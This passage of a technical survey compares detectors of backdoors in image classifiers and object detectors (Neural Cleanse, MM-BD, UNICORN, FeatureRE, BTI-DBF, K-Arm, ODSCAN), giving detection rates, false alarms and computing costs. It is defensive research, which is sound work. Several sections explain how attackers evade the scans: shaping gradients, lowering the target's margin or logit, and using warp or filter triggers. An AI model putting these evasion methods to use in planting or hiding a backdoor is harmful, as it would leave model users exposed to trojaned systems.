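The trigger alone must therefore favour the target class over the source class by at least twice the margin required for an ordinary image. In a real network, this only suggests that the margin will be large, because clean classes can also far exceed τ.

MM-BD checks the largest margin with the kind of p-value test used in *L-RED*, which fits a curve to all the other values. It flags the model if the p-value is below 0.05. The table gives results for a BadNets patch with several source classes. Neural Cleanse used ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other tasks. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target.

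| Task | Detected: MM-BD | Detected: Neural Cleanse | Clean models flagged: MM-BD | Clean models flagged: Neural Cleanse | Seconds: MM-BD | Seconds: Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 100% | 97% | 13% | 43% | 27 | 308 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 100% | 93% | 0% | 47% | 115 | 800 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 90% | 80% | 0% | 70% | 503 | 11,227 |

Each percentage comes from only 30 models, or 10 for TinyImageNet. The false alarms on CIFAR-10 probably occurred because it is hard to fit a curve to nine margins. Lowering the p-value threshold to 0.005 removed them but reduced the overall detection rate on that task from 91% to 82%.

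A clean model can also have one unusually large margin, for instance if one class had far more training images than the others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it was severe. An attacker who controls training can hide the backdoor by reducing the target class's margin and raising those of the other classes. One such model had a p-value of 0.34, although its trigger still worked on 96% of images.

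### What is lost without real images

The methods that use no clean images usually do better in the tables, but they differ from the others in much more than their data, and one image per class is a poor test of Neural Cleanse. A fairer test of whether clean images help would keep the method the same and change only the images.

Chen, Fu and colleagues come close to this by running Neural Cleanse on synthetic images. In road-sign models, it missed square triggers of 2 × 2, 12 × 12 and 16 × 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. In the original tests with real images, Neural Cleanse detected squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels on the same task. The models were different, but the missed 12 × 12 square suggests that the synthetic images weakened detection somewhat. With real images, the two methods performed about equally well. Real images also helped with repair. The attacker's trigger still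 worked on 7–10% of images after retraining with synthetic images and generated triggers, compared with about 3% when clean data was available.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built one detector that uses a single clean image per class and another that uses only noise. They report the same average ROC-AUC, 0.99, for both. The noise-based detector did much worse in Fu and colleagues' tests, where it found 76% of universal patch backdoors on the ImageNet subset, 23% on road signs and none on CIFAR-10.

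Clean images can improve MM-BD too. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out that a clean class with very distinctive features can also have a large margin. They use a few clean images per class to learn which internal features normally identify that class, then penalise inputs that produce those features. This removes most of a clean class's margin but leaves the part of the target class's margin that comes from the trigger. They report significantly better detection than with the original MM-BD.

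Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a broader set of 1,410 models in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. Neural Cleanse with data detected 45% of the backdoored models, MM-BD 39% and FreeEagle 38%.

### When public images are the better substitute

For a model that classifies ordinary photographs, downloading a public image collection takes less computation than inversion and may also work better. Yin and colleagues compared the two for compressing an ImageNet model. They removed half of the model's filters and retrained it to imitate the original, using images from different sources. The compressed model reached 69.8% accuracy with 100,000 real ImageNet images, 66.0% with 127,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the public collection MS COCO, and 60.7% with the best synthetic set. It reached only 54.4% with 9,900 photographs from PASCAL VOC, another public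 collection, so a small public set can be worse than a large synthetic one. Compression is a different task from scanning, but both need images that make the model use its normal features.

The images do not need labels, because the suspect model can supply them. For each target class, the scanner leaves out the images that the model already assigns to that class. It helps to check first that the model's predictions are reasonably confident and spread over many classes. If a road-sign model assigns nearly all the photographs to two signs, the photographs are a poor substitute, and a reconstructed trigger may only show how to move unfamiliar images out of those two classes.

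Public images are least useful for specialised inputs, such as scans of a rare disease or readings from a company's own sensor. FreeEagle and MM-BD are sensible first choices for these inputs because neither needs realistic images. However, neither method reconstructs a trigger, so synthesising images is worth the effort when someone also wants a candidate trigger to inspect or use for repair.

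## Triggers that are not small patches

A reconstructed trigger is only useful if the search could have found the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that is small, is the same for every image, and mixes with the pixels at a fixed place. The size condition comes from the penalty on the mask, and the other two come from the stamping formula. Attackers have used triggers that violate each of these conditions.

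### What the stamping formula cannot express

A faint pattern over the whole image breaks only the first condition. On a 32 × 32 image, noise mixed in at 10% strength has a mask value of 0.1 at each of the 1,024 pixels, so its size is about 102, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 patch. The formula can still represent this trigger, and part of the pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor.

A mask and a pattern cannot always reproduce a colour filter of the kind found in photo apps. For example, a filter that raises contrast might change brightness 40 to 20 and brightness 200 to 220. One mask value and one pattern colour could do this only if the mask value were −0.25, but the search only allows values from 0 to 1.

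Other triggers make a different change to every image. WaNet, a common test attack, warps the picture slightly. Each pixel takes its new value from nearby pixels, so edges shift but a plain sky hardly changes. BppAttack reduces the number of brightness levels, for example from 256 to 32. The input-aware attack generates a new noise pattern for each image.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) report tests of Neural Cleanse on triggers that are not small patches. The table also includes a test by Sun and colleagues.

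| Trigger | Tested by | Result for Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | Xu and colleagues | Right target in 100% of trials |
| Stripes over the whole image | Sun and colleagues | Found 10–11% of poisoned classes |
| Colour filter | Wang, Mei and colleagues | Detected 2 of 20 models |
| Slight warp | Wang, Mei and colleagues | Detected 8 of 20 models |
| Slight warp | Xu and colleagues | Right target in 16% of trials |
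| New pattern for each image | Xu and colleagues | Right target in 18% of trials |
| Fewer brightness levels | Xu and colleagues | Right target in 16% of trials |

With strong stripes, as with very large squares, the target's mask is probably about as large as those of the clean classes, so no class stands out in the scan. With a filter or a warp, the search returns a pattern that works poorly on new images. Wang, Mei and colleagues measured success rates of 62–74% for these patterns, compared with 92% for a patch. Users can notice this by checking success rates, but not by looking only at mask sizes. The scan can also point to the wrong class. Its 16–18% rate of identifying the right target is only slightly better than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

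### Searching the activations instead of the pixels

A warp changes different pixels in every image, yet the model gives all warped images the same label. Wang, Mei and colleagues therefore looked for what these images have in common inside the network (*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, 2022). In CIFAR-10 models with six kinds of backdoor, they found that most triggered images, unlike clean ones, produced similar activations in a small group of neurons, whatever the picture showed.

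Their method, FeatureRE, applies the stamping formula to activations. It cuts the network after the last convolutional layer. Let *a* be the activations of a clean image at the cut, *g* the rest of the network, and *t* the values that triggered images share. The mask *m* now selects neurons instead of pixels. For each candidate target *y*ₜ, FeatureRE minimises

ℓ(*y*ₜ, *g*((1 − *m*) · *a* + *m* · *t*)).

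Nothing in this expression ensures that a real image could produce the values *t*. FeatureRE therefore also trains a U-Net, a network that takes an image and returns another of the same size, to alter clean images so that they produce *t*. The search limits three things:

- how far the altered image may differ from the original;
- how much the selected activations may vary between altered images;
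- how many neurons the mask may select, by default 5% of the layer.

The trigger may change every pixel, but only slightly. FeatureRE flags a model if the shared activations produce the target class on more than 80% of images.

Wang, Mei and colleagues report that FeatureRE distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average accuracy of 93%, using ten clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, they tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack, and detection accuracy was 98% for patches, 93% for filters and warps, and 95% for input-aware triggers. For warps on digits and road signs, it was 90%. The test on a 200-class subset of ImageNet had only five backdoored and five clean models, and FeatureRE missed one of the backdoored models. When an attacker trained the model to avoid shared activations, detection accuracy fell to 65%, but the model's accuracy on clean images also fell,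 from 94% to 87%.

FeatureRE is slow mainly because it trains a new U-Net for every candidate target. It took more than three minutes in Xu and colleagues' timing test on CIFAR-10.

The same researchers found much weaker results than the original paper. FeatureRE identified the right target in 18% of trials with warps and 22% with input-aware triggers. However, they judged it by how the model classified the U-Net's images, whereas the original test substituted the shared activations directly. FeatureRE can also repair a model by reversing the sign of the selected activations. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, this reduced the warp's attack success rate from 99.6% to 0.02%, so FeatureRE seems to have found the right neurons even though its images did not work as triggers. After the same repair, an ordinary patch still succeeded on 35% of images.

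### Letting the search choose the transformation

UNICORN, from the same team, keeps the stamping formula but lets the search choose where to apply it:

*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*) · φ(*x*) + *m* · *t*).

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. If the trigger is a warp or a filter, a suitable φ could turn it into a fixed pattern in the new representation. Nobody knows the right φ in advance, so UNICORN trains two U-Nets to approximate φ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

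The search requires that an image converted to the new representation and back nearly match the original. It also limits the mask to 10% of the new representation and requires the triggered image to look similar to the clean one. Even with these limits, two trained networks can alter an image in many ways unrelated to a backdoor.

UNICORN therefore also requires the model to give the target class when up to 10% of the activations come from a triggered image and the rest from a different clean image. A backdoor should meet this requirement because the trigger overrides whatever else the image contains. In one CIFAR-10 architecture, removing the requirement lowered the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to 65%.

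Wang, Mei and colleagues tested UNICORN on eight attacks, using CIFAR-10 and a 200-class ImageNet subset, with ten clean images per class. On average, the reconstructed triggers succeeded on 95.6% of unseen images. This average covers only backdoored models, so it is not a detection rate. In a detection test on CIFAR-10, UNICORN found 19 of 20 models with patches, all 20 with filters and 18 of 20 with warps, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. Neural Cleanse did equally well on patches. Adding the mixing requirement to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy on filters from 52.5% to only 55%, so the learned transformation is essential.

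UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse in this comparison. Xu and colleagues' timings imply that it takes more than 20 minutes on a CIFAR-10 model. Yang and colleagues left UNICORN out of their tests with 40 classes because it was too slow.

Yang and colleagues also found that UNICORN detected only 54% of patch backdoors on CIFAR-10, compared with the 95% accuracy in the original paper. They attribute the difference to the share of poisoned training images, which was 0.1% in their test and 5% in the original. But UNICORN also raised a false alarm in 48% of trials on clean models, which a lower poisoning rate cannot explain. A search this flexible may find effective transformations in clean models too.

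### Starting with the features of clean images

FeatureRE and UNICORN search for the backdoor's activations directly, although the user has no triggered image to learn from. Xu and colleagues start with what the user does have, clean images. Their method, BTI-DBF, first looks for a mask *m* that separates the activations needed for normal classification from the rest. For clean images with correct labels *y*, it minimises

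ℓ(*y*, *g*(*m* · *a*)) − ℓ(*y*, *g*((1 − *m*) · *a*)).

The result is low when the selected activations alone give the right answer and the remaining ones give a wrong answer. BTI-DBF then trains a U-Net to alter images slightly, so that the selected activations stay almost unchanged and the others move as far as possible. The suspected target is the class the model gives to most of the altered images.

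BTI-DBF doesn't try each class in turn, so it took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10. The fastest of the other five methods took more than three times as long. However, BTI-DBF needs more clean images. The main tests used 5% of the training set, or 250 images per class on CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues report that BTI-DBF identified the correct target class in 94–100% of trials for every attack they tried on CIFAR-10, road signs and a 100-class ImageNet subset. But every model in this test had a backdoor. The method always returns whichever class is most common, so it cannot report that a model is clean. When Yang and colleagues ran it on clean models, it flagged all of them.

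Researchers retesting BTI-DBF found that it flagged every clean model, so they added a threshold on the share of altered images that receive the most common class. With the strictest threshold, BTI-DBF passed 40% of clean CIFAR-10 models but detected only 12% of patch backdoors. With a lenient threshold, it detected 72% of patch backdoors, compared with 100% in the original paper, but again passed no clean model.

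The method is more convincing for repair, where the user may already know the model has a backdoor. Retraining on the altered images with correct labels reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. Xu and colleagues also repaired a full ImageNet-1k model, reducing a patch trigger's success rate from 99.6% to 4.2%. They did not test whether BTI-DBF could detect a backdoor in a model of that size.

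### Removing a class's ordinary features

Yang and colleagues use a similar mask to make existing detectors more sensitive. Their method, Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO), is the one that improved MM-BD. It handles clean classes with very distinctive features, and also helps when a weak backdoor raises the target class's score too little to make it stand out.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has two features. Clean images of each class use only the first, and a backdoor in class A also uses the second. Class A has the weights (3, 1) and clean class B has (4, 0). For inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of the weight vector, which is about 3.2 for A and 4 for B, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search is limited to directions perpendicular to the features that clean images use, the highest score is 1 for A and 0 for B.

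In a deep network, CSO learns a separate mask for each class from a few clean images. It then adds a penalty to the detector's objective:

*J*ₜ + λ · average of max(0, cos(*a*′, *v*ₜ · *a*)).

*J*ₜ is the original objective for class *t*: the negative margin for MM-BD, and the usual classification loss plus the size penalty for Neural Cleanse. *a*′ contains the activations of the candidate input, and *v*ₜ · *a* contains the ordinary features of a clean image from that class. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

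Yang and colleagues made their tests difficult by poisoning only as many training images as the attack needed to work. The table shows results for universal backdoors on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from ten models, with five runs on each, and a detection counts only if the method identifies the right target. The BTI-DBF column uses the lenient threshold.

| | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | MM-BD | MM-BD + CSO |
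|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models passed | 72% | 70% | 52% | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Patch | 90% | 100% | 54% | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| Faint chessboard over the image | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Warp | 26% | 54% | 56% | 34% | 90% | 88% |
| New pattern for each image | 44% | 74% | 34% | 32% | 76% | 84% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 0% | 18% | 40% | 6% | 0% | 36% |

CSO helped Neural Cleanse and MM-BD with most attacks, but Neural Cleanse still raised many false alarms. On 40 classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Neural Cleanse correctly cleared 10% of clean models without CSO and 28% with it. MM-BD with CSO cleared 88%. On road signs, MM-BD cleared 76% of clean models alone and 86% with CSO.

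Label-specific backdoors remain harder to detect. For a warp that works on only one source class, CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 20%. For a patch with one source class, it raised the rate from 66% to 96%. The 96% fell to 70% when the attacker also stamped the trigger on training images from other classes and kept their correct labels, as in TrojAI's test models. This training makes the trigger more specific to its source class and apparently harder to find.

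With 10% of the training images poisoned, MM-BD with CSO detected 88–96% of warp, input-aware and BppAttack backdoors, so the low rates partly reflect the difficult setting. CSO needs about ten clean images per class, and Yang and colleagues describe the extra running time as modest. The team that developed both MM-BD and CSO produced these results. UNICORN and BTI-DBF performed much worse when other researchers tested them, which is a reason to expect somewhat weaker results from MM-BD with CSO in independent tests.

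### Moving away from the image's own class

Neural Cleanse can reconstruct features of the target class, such as faces, instead of the trigger. Sun and colleagues designed Isolate Trigger to avoid this. They paid particular attention to attacks such as CASSOCK and HCB, which exploit the assumptions of earlier detectors.

The first stage, called Steps, computes the change that would make the model more certain of an image's current class, then applies the opposite change and records the class the model now gives. It does this without choosing a target class in advance. If the model has a backdoor, many images should end up in the backdoor's target class. For each source class, Steps counts the images that land in each other class, divides those counts into two clusters, and reports the classes that receive unusually many images.

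The second stage tries to locate the trigger. The user trains a comparison model *f*ₛ on the available clean images, then makes small changes at different places in an image. For each change *i*, the method calculates

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)‖ − ‖*f*ₛ(*x*) − *f*ₛ(*x*ᵢ)‖,

where *x*ᵢ is the changed image and *f* is the suspect model. Sun and colleagues expect ordinary class features to have the strongest effect, the trigger a weaker one and noise the weakest. They therefore keep only places with a middling value and repeat the search there.

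They tested the method on digits, road signs and an 83-class face-recognition model. With both stages, it found at least 98% of poisoned classes in six of seven combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was the striped pattern on road signs, where it found 83% and Neural Cleanse found 10%.

The overall accuracy of 96–99% is less informative because it counts classes instead of models. On a road-sign model with one poisoned class out of 43, a detector that flagged nothing would score 97.7%. At 98% accuracy, a detector would still misjudge almost one class per model, so these figures don't show how often it would flag a clean model.

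Steps is fast because it does not try every target. It took 0.5 seconds per image on faces, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse. The second stage took 541 seconds, so Sun and colleagues use it only on classes that Steps has flagged. It also needs a comparison model that can recognise ordinary features, which may be hard to train when clean images are scarce.

### Backdoors that gradients do not lead to

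All these methods follow gradients, which lead to a trigger only if small changes towards it already raise the target's probability. Reese and colleagues describe research from the TrojAI programme on why this often works. The outputs of many backdoored models change slowly around a triggered input, so patterns close to the trigger have a similar effect, which gives the search a larger region to find.

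*Gradient Shaping* (2023) introduced GRASP, which strengthens existing backdoor attacks against trigger inversion by changing how the model responds near the trigger. Searching for warps and filters as well as patches covers more kinds of trigger, but the gradients may still not lead the search to the right one.

A negative scan is therefore good evidence only against backdoors that the method would probably have found. Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and a scan detects 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. After a negative result, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%. If attackers have shaped their backdoors so that the scan detects only 10%, the probability falls only to 0.95%. The user cannot tell from the scan which case applies. Running several gradient-based methods helps less than it seems, because the same backdoor may evade all of them.

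## Scanning a model with 1,000 classes

Neural Cleanse repeats its search for a trigger for every class, so a scan that takes minutes on a model with ten classes can take days on one with 1,000. The usual test case is ImageNet-1k, which many publicly shared image models are trained on before being adapted to other tasks.

### The cost formula

The time for a scan by trigger inversion is roughly

searches × steps per search × images per step × time for one forward and backward pass.

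The forward pass computes the model's answer for an image, and the backward pass computes the gradient. Scanning a model with *N* classes takes *N* searches for universal backdoors, one for each possible target, and *N*(*N* − 1) searches for label-specific backdoors, one for each ordered pair of source and target.

Suppose a graphics processor completes 500 forward and backward passes per second, and each search takes 1,000 steps with 32 images per step. One search then needs 32,000 passes, which take 64 seconds. Scanning 1,000 classes for universal backdoors, with one search per class, takes about 18 hours.

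Measured times for Neural Cleanse fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for their face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total, on an Nvidia Titan X. They report that a full scan of more complicated models, such as the face models from the Trojan Attack, can take up to 17 days. Shen and colleagues measured 221,000 seconds (about 61 hours) for VGG16 ImageNet models on a newer Quadro RTX 6000.

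| Model | Image size | Classes | Seconds per class | Whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face, 8 layers | 55 × 47 | 1,283 | 14.6 | 5.2 hours |
| Trojan Attack face models, 16 layers | 224 × 224 | 2,622 | up to 560 | up to 17 days |
| VGG16 on ImageNet-1k, 16 layers | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 221 | 61 hours |

The larger face models have only twice as many classes as YouTube Face, but each class takes up to 38 times as long to scan. Their images have 19 times as many pixels and pass through a deeper network. The number of classes alone is therefore a poor predictor of scan time. Timing the search on two or three classes and multiplying the average by the number of classes gives a better estimate.

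The searches are independent, so ten processors finish them in about a tenth of the time one would take. The total computation stays the same, which matters to anyone who rents processors or has many models to scan.

### From 1,000 classes to 999,000 pairs

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) runs a separate search for every ordered pair of classes. The next table shows how quickly the number of searches and the total time grow with the number of classes, assuming the 221 seconds per search measured on VGG16.

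| Classes | Universal: searches | Universal: time | Label-specific: searches | Label-specific: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.2 hours | 380 | 23 hours |
| 100 | 100 | 6 hours | 9,900 | 25 days |
| 200 | 200 | 12 hours | 39,800 | 102 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 61 hours | 999,000 | 7 years |

The last column assumes that a search for one pair takes as long as a search for one target class. A pair search may be faster, because it needs images from only one source class. With 20 images per class, a universal search that uses every available image processes 19,980 images per pass, whereas a pair search processes 20. One pass of every search comes to about 20 million images in either scan, so the two scans would take equally long if every search needed the same number of passes. In practice, a universal search can work with far fewer images, and a pair search still needs many steps even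 with 20. Seven years is therefore a rough upper estimate, but the true figure is still far too long for a routine check.

Shen and colleagues could not complete a label-specific Neural Cleanse scan on ImageNet, and they list its time as more than a million seconds, or about 12 days. Neural Cleanse also failed to finish within 15 hours on a TrojAI model with only 23 classes, and so 506 pairs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation for label-specific backdoors from a factor of *N* to a factor of log *N*, but they left its evaluation to future work. For 1,000 classes, it would need about 10,000 searches instead of 999,000, which would take 26 days at the VGG16 rate. Repeatedly halving the source classes and keeping the half that gives the smaller trigger would probably miss a trigger that works on only one class, because the first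 search would require success on all 500 classes in a half. The algorithm would therefore need a different way to choose a half.

### Stopping most searches early

The first steps of a search already give a rough estimate of the trigger's size, and most of the remaining steps only refine it. To save time, Wang and colleagues run a few steps for every class, then complete the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest triggers so far. This shortcut is known as pre-selection.

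On the 1,283-class face model, around 80 of the top 100 classes stayed the same from one step to the next after about ten steps. As a precaution, the first stage ended only when the overlap had stayed above 50 for ten steps in a row. This stage took 35 minutes for all the classes. Completing the search for the top 100 and for 100 other classes picked at random took another 44 minutes. The whole scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2.

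The random classes are necessary for the outlier test because the top 100 all have unusually small triggers. Without the random classes, the median would be too low and the target would stand out less. With them, the target's anomaly index was 3.92, almost the same as the 3.91 from the full scan. The shortened scan also flagged nine clean classes, compared with 23 in the full scan.

Pre-selection fails if the target's trigger shrinks slowly at first. Shen and colleagues show this on a TrojAI model with 14 classes and a universal backdoor. After ten steps, the target's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so the target was not among the five classes kept, and nothing later in the scan could correct this. On the training models from the first four TrojAI rounds, Neural Cleanse with pre-selection classified only 58% of models correctly on average.

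The time saved is also limited, because every class still needs the first few steps. On ImageNet, pre-selection reduced the time from 61 hours to 12. Completing the search for 100 classes, at 221 seconds each, took about half of the 12 hours, and the first stage probably took most of the rest.

### K-Arm: deciding again after every round

Shen and colleagues designed K-Arm to avoid making a final choice so early. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines, or arms, without knowing which pays best. In K-Arm, each arm is a possible target class or a possible source-target pair. A model with *N* classes has *N* + *N*(*N* − 1) = *N*² arms, or a million for ImageNet-1k.

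The scan works in short rounds. Each round searches on one arm until it finds a smaller trigger than before that still succeeds on at least 99% of the images, or stops after ten passes over them.

1. Every arm gets two warm-up rounds.
2. The scanner draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3, it picks an arm at random. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the highest score.
3. The chosen arm gets one more round, and the scanner updates its score.
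4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a trigger is small enough or the time runs out.

The score rewards triggers that shrink quickly and triggers that are already small:

*A* = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size.

The sizes are L1 norms of the mask, and the first size belongs to the first trigger that worked on the arm. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise shrinking and contradicts its own explanation.)

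For example, suppose that after 20 seconds each, the trigger for class A has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,000 and the trigger for class B from 900 to 800. A scores 50 + 100 = 150 and B scores 5 + 125 = 130, so A gets the next round although its trigger is still larger. If A's trigger has only shrunk to 950 after 60 seconds in total, A's score falls to about 123 and the scanner switches to B. The random choices give arms with low scores a chance to improve.

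Shen and colleagues tracked 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. The true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of them after the warm-up, and in about 90% by the end of the scan. Giving every arm a longer warm-up would not be a good substitute, because the models needed different numbers of warm-up rounds, and even 20 for every arm would take too much computation.

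### Pre-screening by logits

With a million arms, even two warm-up rounds per arm take too long. Shen and colleagues therefore use the logits, the model's raw scores for each class, to discard most arms before the search starts.

When an attacker poisons training images from many classes, they add the trigger to each image and give it the target label. The model may therefore also learn a weak association between the ordinary objects in those images and the target class, which would make the target's logit somewhat high even on clean images. For universal backdoors, the scanner keeps a class only if its logit is in the top 25% of all classes on at least 65% of the clean images. It keeps a pair of source and target classes only if the target's logit is in the top 25% on at least 90% of the source class's clean images.

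This check needs only one forward pass per image and no gradients. On ImageNet, it reduced the 1,000 possible target classes to 20. In TrojAI rounds two to four, it cut K-Arm's average time from 1,773 seconds to 138, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. Adding the symmetry test, which compares the triggers in both directions between two classes, raised accuracy to 89% and the time to 278 seconds.

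Checking the logits can also find backdoors that checking trigger size misses. Shen and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four for CIFAR-10 and four for road signs, whose triggers differ from image to image. A slightly stricter version of the logit check identified the target class in all eight and raised no false alarms on eight clean models. The sample is small, but this kind of trigger is difficult for methods that look for one fixed pattern.

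If pre-screening discards the true target, no later round can choose it, which is the weakness K-Arm was meant to avoid. An attacker can try to cause this by training the model to keep the target's logit low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models. As they strengthened the penalty on the target's logit, K-Arm's detection rate fell from 100% to 70% and then to 40%. The models' accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71% and then to 66%, which a buyer might notice. They did not repeat the test on ImageNet, where the scan depends much more on pre-screening. An attacker who edits the weights directly may evade pre-screening without trying to, because the model then never learns from triggered images with the target label.

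### Results on ImageNet-1k

Shen and colleagues tested two kinds of backdoored ImageNet models. Seven VGG16 models had universal patch triggers planted with the Trojan Attack. Six models, each with a different architecture, had label-specific backdoors. They compared both groups with the same seven clean models. In the table, accuracy is the share of all models, clean and backdoored, that the scanner classified correctly.

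| Method | Universal: accuracy | Universal: seconds | Label-specific: accuracy | Label-specific: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 71% | 221,000 | did not finish | over 1,000,000 |
| Neural Cleanse with pre-selection | 64% | 43,000 | 54% | 171,000 |
| ABS | 100% | 4,900 | 100% | 389,000 |
| K-Arm | 88% | 19,000 | 85% | 86,000 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 100% | 224 | 85% | 2,000 |
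| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test | not tested | not tested | 100% | 4,000 |

For universal backdoors, K-Arm with pre-screening took less than four minutes. It was almost 1,000 times as fast as Neural Cleanse and more accurate. For label-specific backdoors, K-Arm with the symmetry test took a little over an hour. ABS made no errors either, so these results favour K-Arm over ABS only for its speed.

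These times show that a scan of 1,000 classes need not take days. The accuracy figures are much less certain because they come from only 13 backdoored and 7 clean models, all from 2021 or earlier. A scanner that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still have about a 6% chance of clearing all seven. The universal backdoors also came from one attack on one architecture, so the result is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on other attacks or architectures.

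In the label-specific scan, K-Arm without pre-screening took 86,000 seconds, or less than 0.1 seconds for each of the 999,000 pairs. That seems too short for two warm-up rounds on every pair, so the scan probably covered fewer pairs than the method's description implies.

For ImageNet models, K-Arm uses a fixed trigger-size limit of 350 pixels, about 0.7% of a 224 × 224 image. This avoids the many false alarms that an anomaly index threshold of 2 produces with 1,000 classes, but the right limit depends on the attack and the search. Wang and colleagues reconstructed triggers of sizes 311 and 574 from the Trojan Attack's face models, which use images of the same size. A limit of 350 would have caught only one of these two backdoors, although K-Arm might have found smaller triggers.

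### One search for all classes

Another way to save time is to search without choosing a target class first. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search for a small change that moves all images into the same class, whichever class that is. The method therefore needs only one search, however many classes the model has. Scanning ten backdoored road-sign models took about two hours, compared with more than nine hours for Neural Cleanse.

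On road signs, which have 43 classes, the single search was about 4.5 times as fast as Neural Cleanse, which searches each class separately. The speedup was less than 43-fold because the single search took about 12 minutes per model, roughly as long as ten Neural Cleanse searches. If the time per search stayed the same with 1,000 classes, the single search would be about 100 times as fast. However, the experiments covered only road signs and CIFAR-10, and a search that can end in any of 1,000 classes may take longer or settle on a natural trigger.

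Training DeepInspect's single generator also takes longer than one search, so it is less than 1,000 times faster than running a separate search for each class.

### Object detectors: many searches even with few classes

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and assigns the object a class. A backdoor can make the detector mislabel an object, overlook it, report an object that is not there, or move an object's box. *ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, adapted trigger inversion to these models.

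For an object detector, the search has to cover the trigger's position and the final box as well as the target class, because the trigger may work only near a certain object and the attacker may want the box to appear in a particular place. A 300 × 300 pixel image has about two billion possible boxes, so trying every combination is impossible, even for a detector with only a few classes.

ODSCAN narrows down the possibilities in several steps:

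1. It stamps random patches on or near objects in clean images and records which other classes then receive high scores. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of source and target class. Background counts as a class, so the scan also covers objects that appear or disappear.
2. For each pair, it searches for a trigger close to the source object. At first, the search tries to change the class of every box near the object.
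3. After this warm-up, it gives more weight to boxes that have started to move towards the target class. Boxes that hardly react no longer dominate the gradient.
4. It flags the model if a trigger succeeds on at least 60% of the images and the detector is at least 80% confident in its answer. The confidence requirement helps to exclude natural triggers.

ODSCAN can search among the boxes that the detector already computes, because these cover most places where an object could be. SSD, a common detector, computes 8,732 boxes for every image and then discards nearly all of them. The search can use gradients because the full set of boxes changes smoothly with the pixels, unlike the set that remains after discarding.

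Cheng and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse took an average of about 50 hours per model (from 2 to 167, depending on the detector and dataset), while ODSCAN took seven minutes (from 3 to 13). Much of the speedup comes from choosing class pairs in ODSCAN's first step. In a test on 24 models, skipping this choice increased the time from 449 to 8,565 seconds and did not improve accuracy.

ODSCAN classified 95% of the TrojAI object detectors correctly, compared with 58% for Neural Cleanse and 61% for ABS, which was about as fast as ODSCAN. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse and ABS because Cheng and colleagues had to adapt them from image classification. The result on TrojAI's hidden test models is stronger evidence. In the later of the programme's two rounds on object detectors, ODSCAN had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, and the next best entry had 0.76.

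The shortcut again causes the scan to miss some attacks. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which one trigger disrupts the detection of every object in the scene. ODSCAN fails on these attacks because they have no particular source and target class and the trigger works from anywhere in the image.

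Their own method, DistScan, runs the detector on clean images without searching for a trigger. It counts how often each class occurs among the boxes before the detector discards most of them, and compares the result with the class frequencies in the training data. A large difference suggests a backdoor. DistScan classified 97% of 288 detectors correctly on average, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those same models. A user also needs the training data's class frequencies, which not every developer publishes.

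### What "ImageNet" means in a test

Tests "on ImageNet" do not always use a model with all 1,000 classes. FreeEagle's tests used a subset of 20 classes, BTI-DBF's detection tests used 100, and those of UNICORN and FeatureRE used 200. MM-BD's largest test used TinyImageNet, which also has 200 classes and has images of only 64 × 64 pixels. A model with 200 classes needs a fifth as many universal searches as one with 1,000, and only 4% as many label-specific searches. Smaller images also reduce the computation needed for each search.

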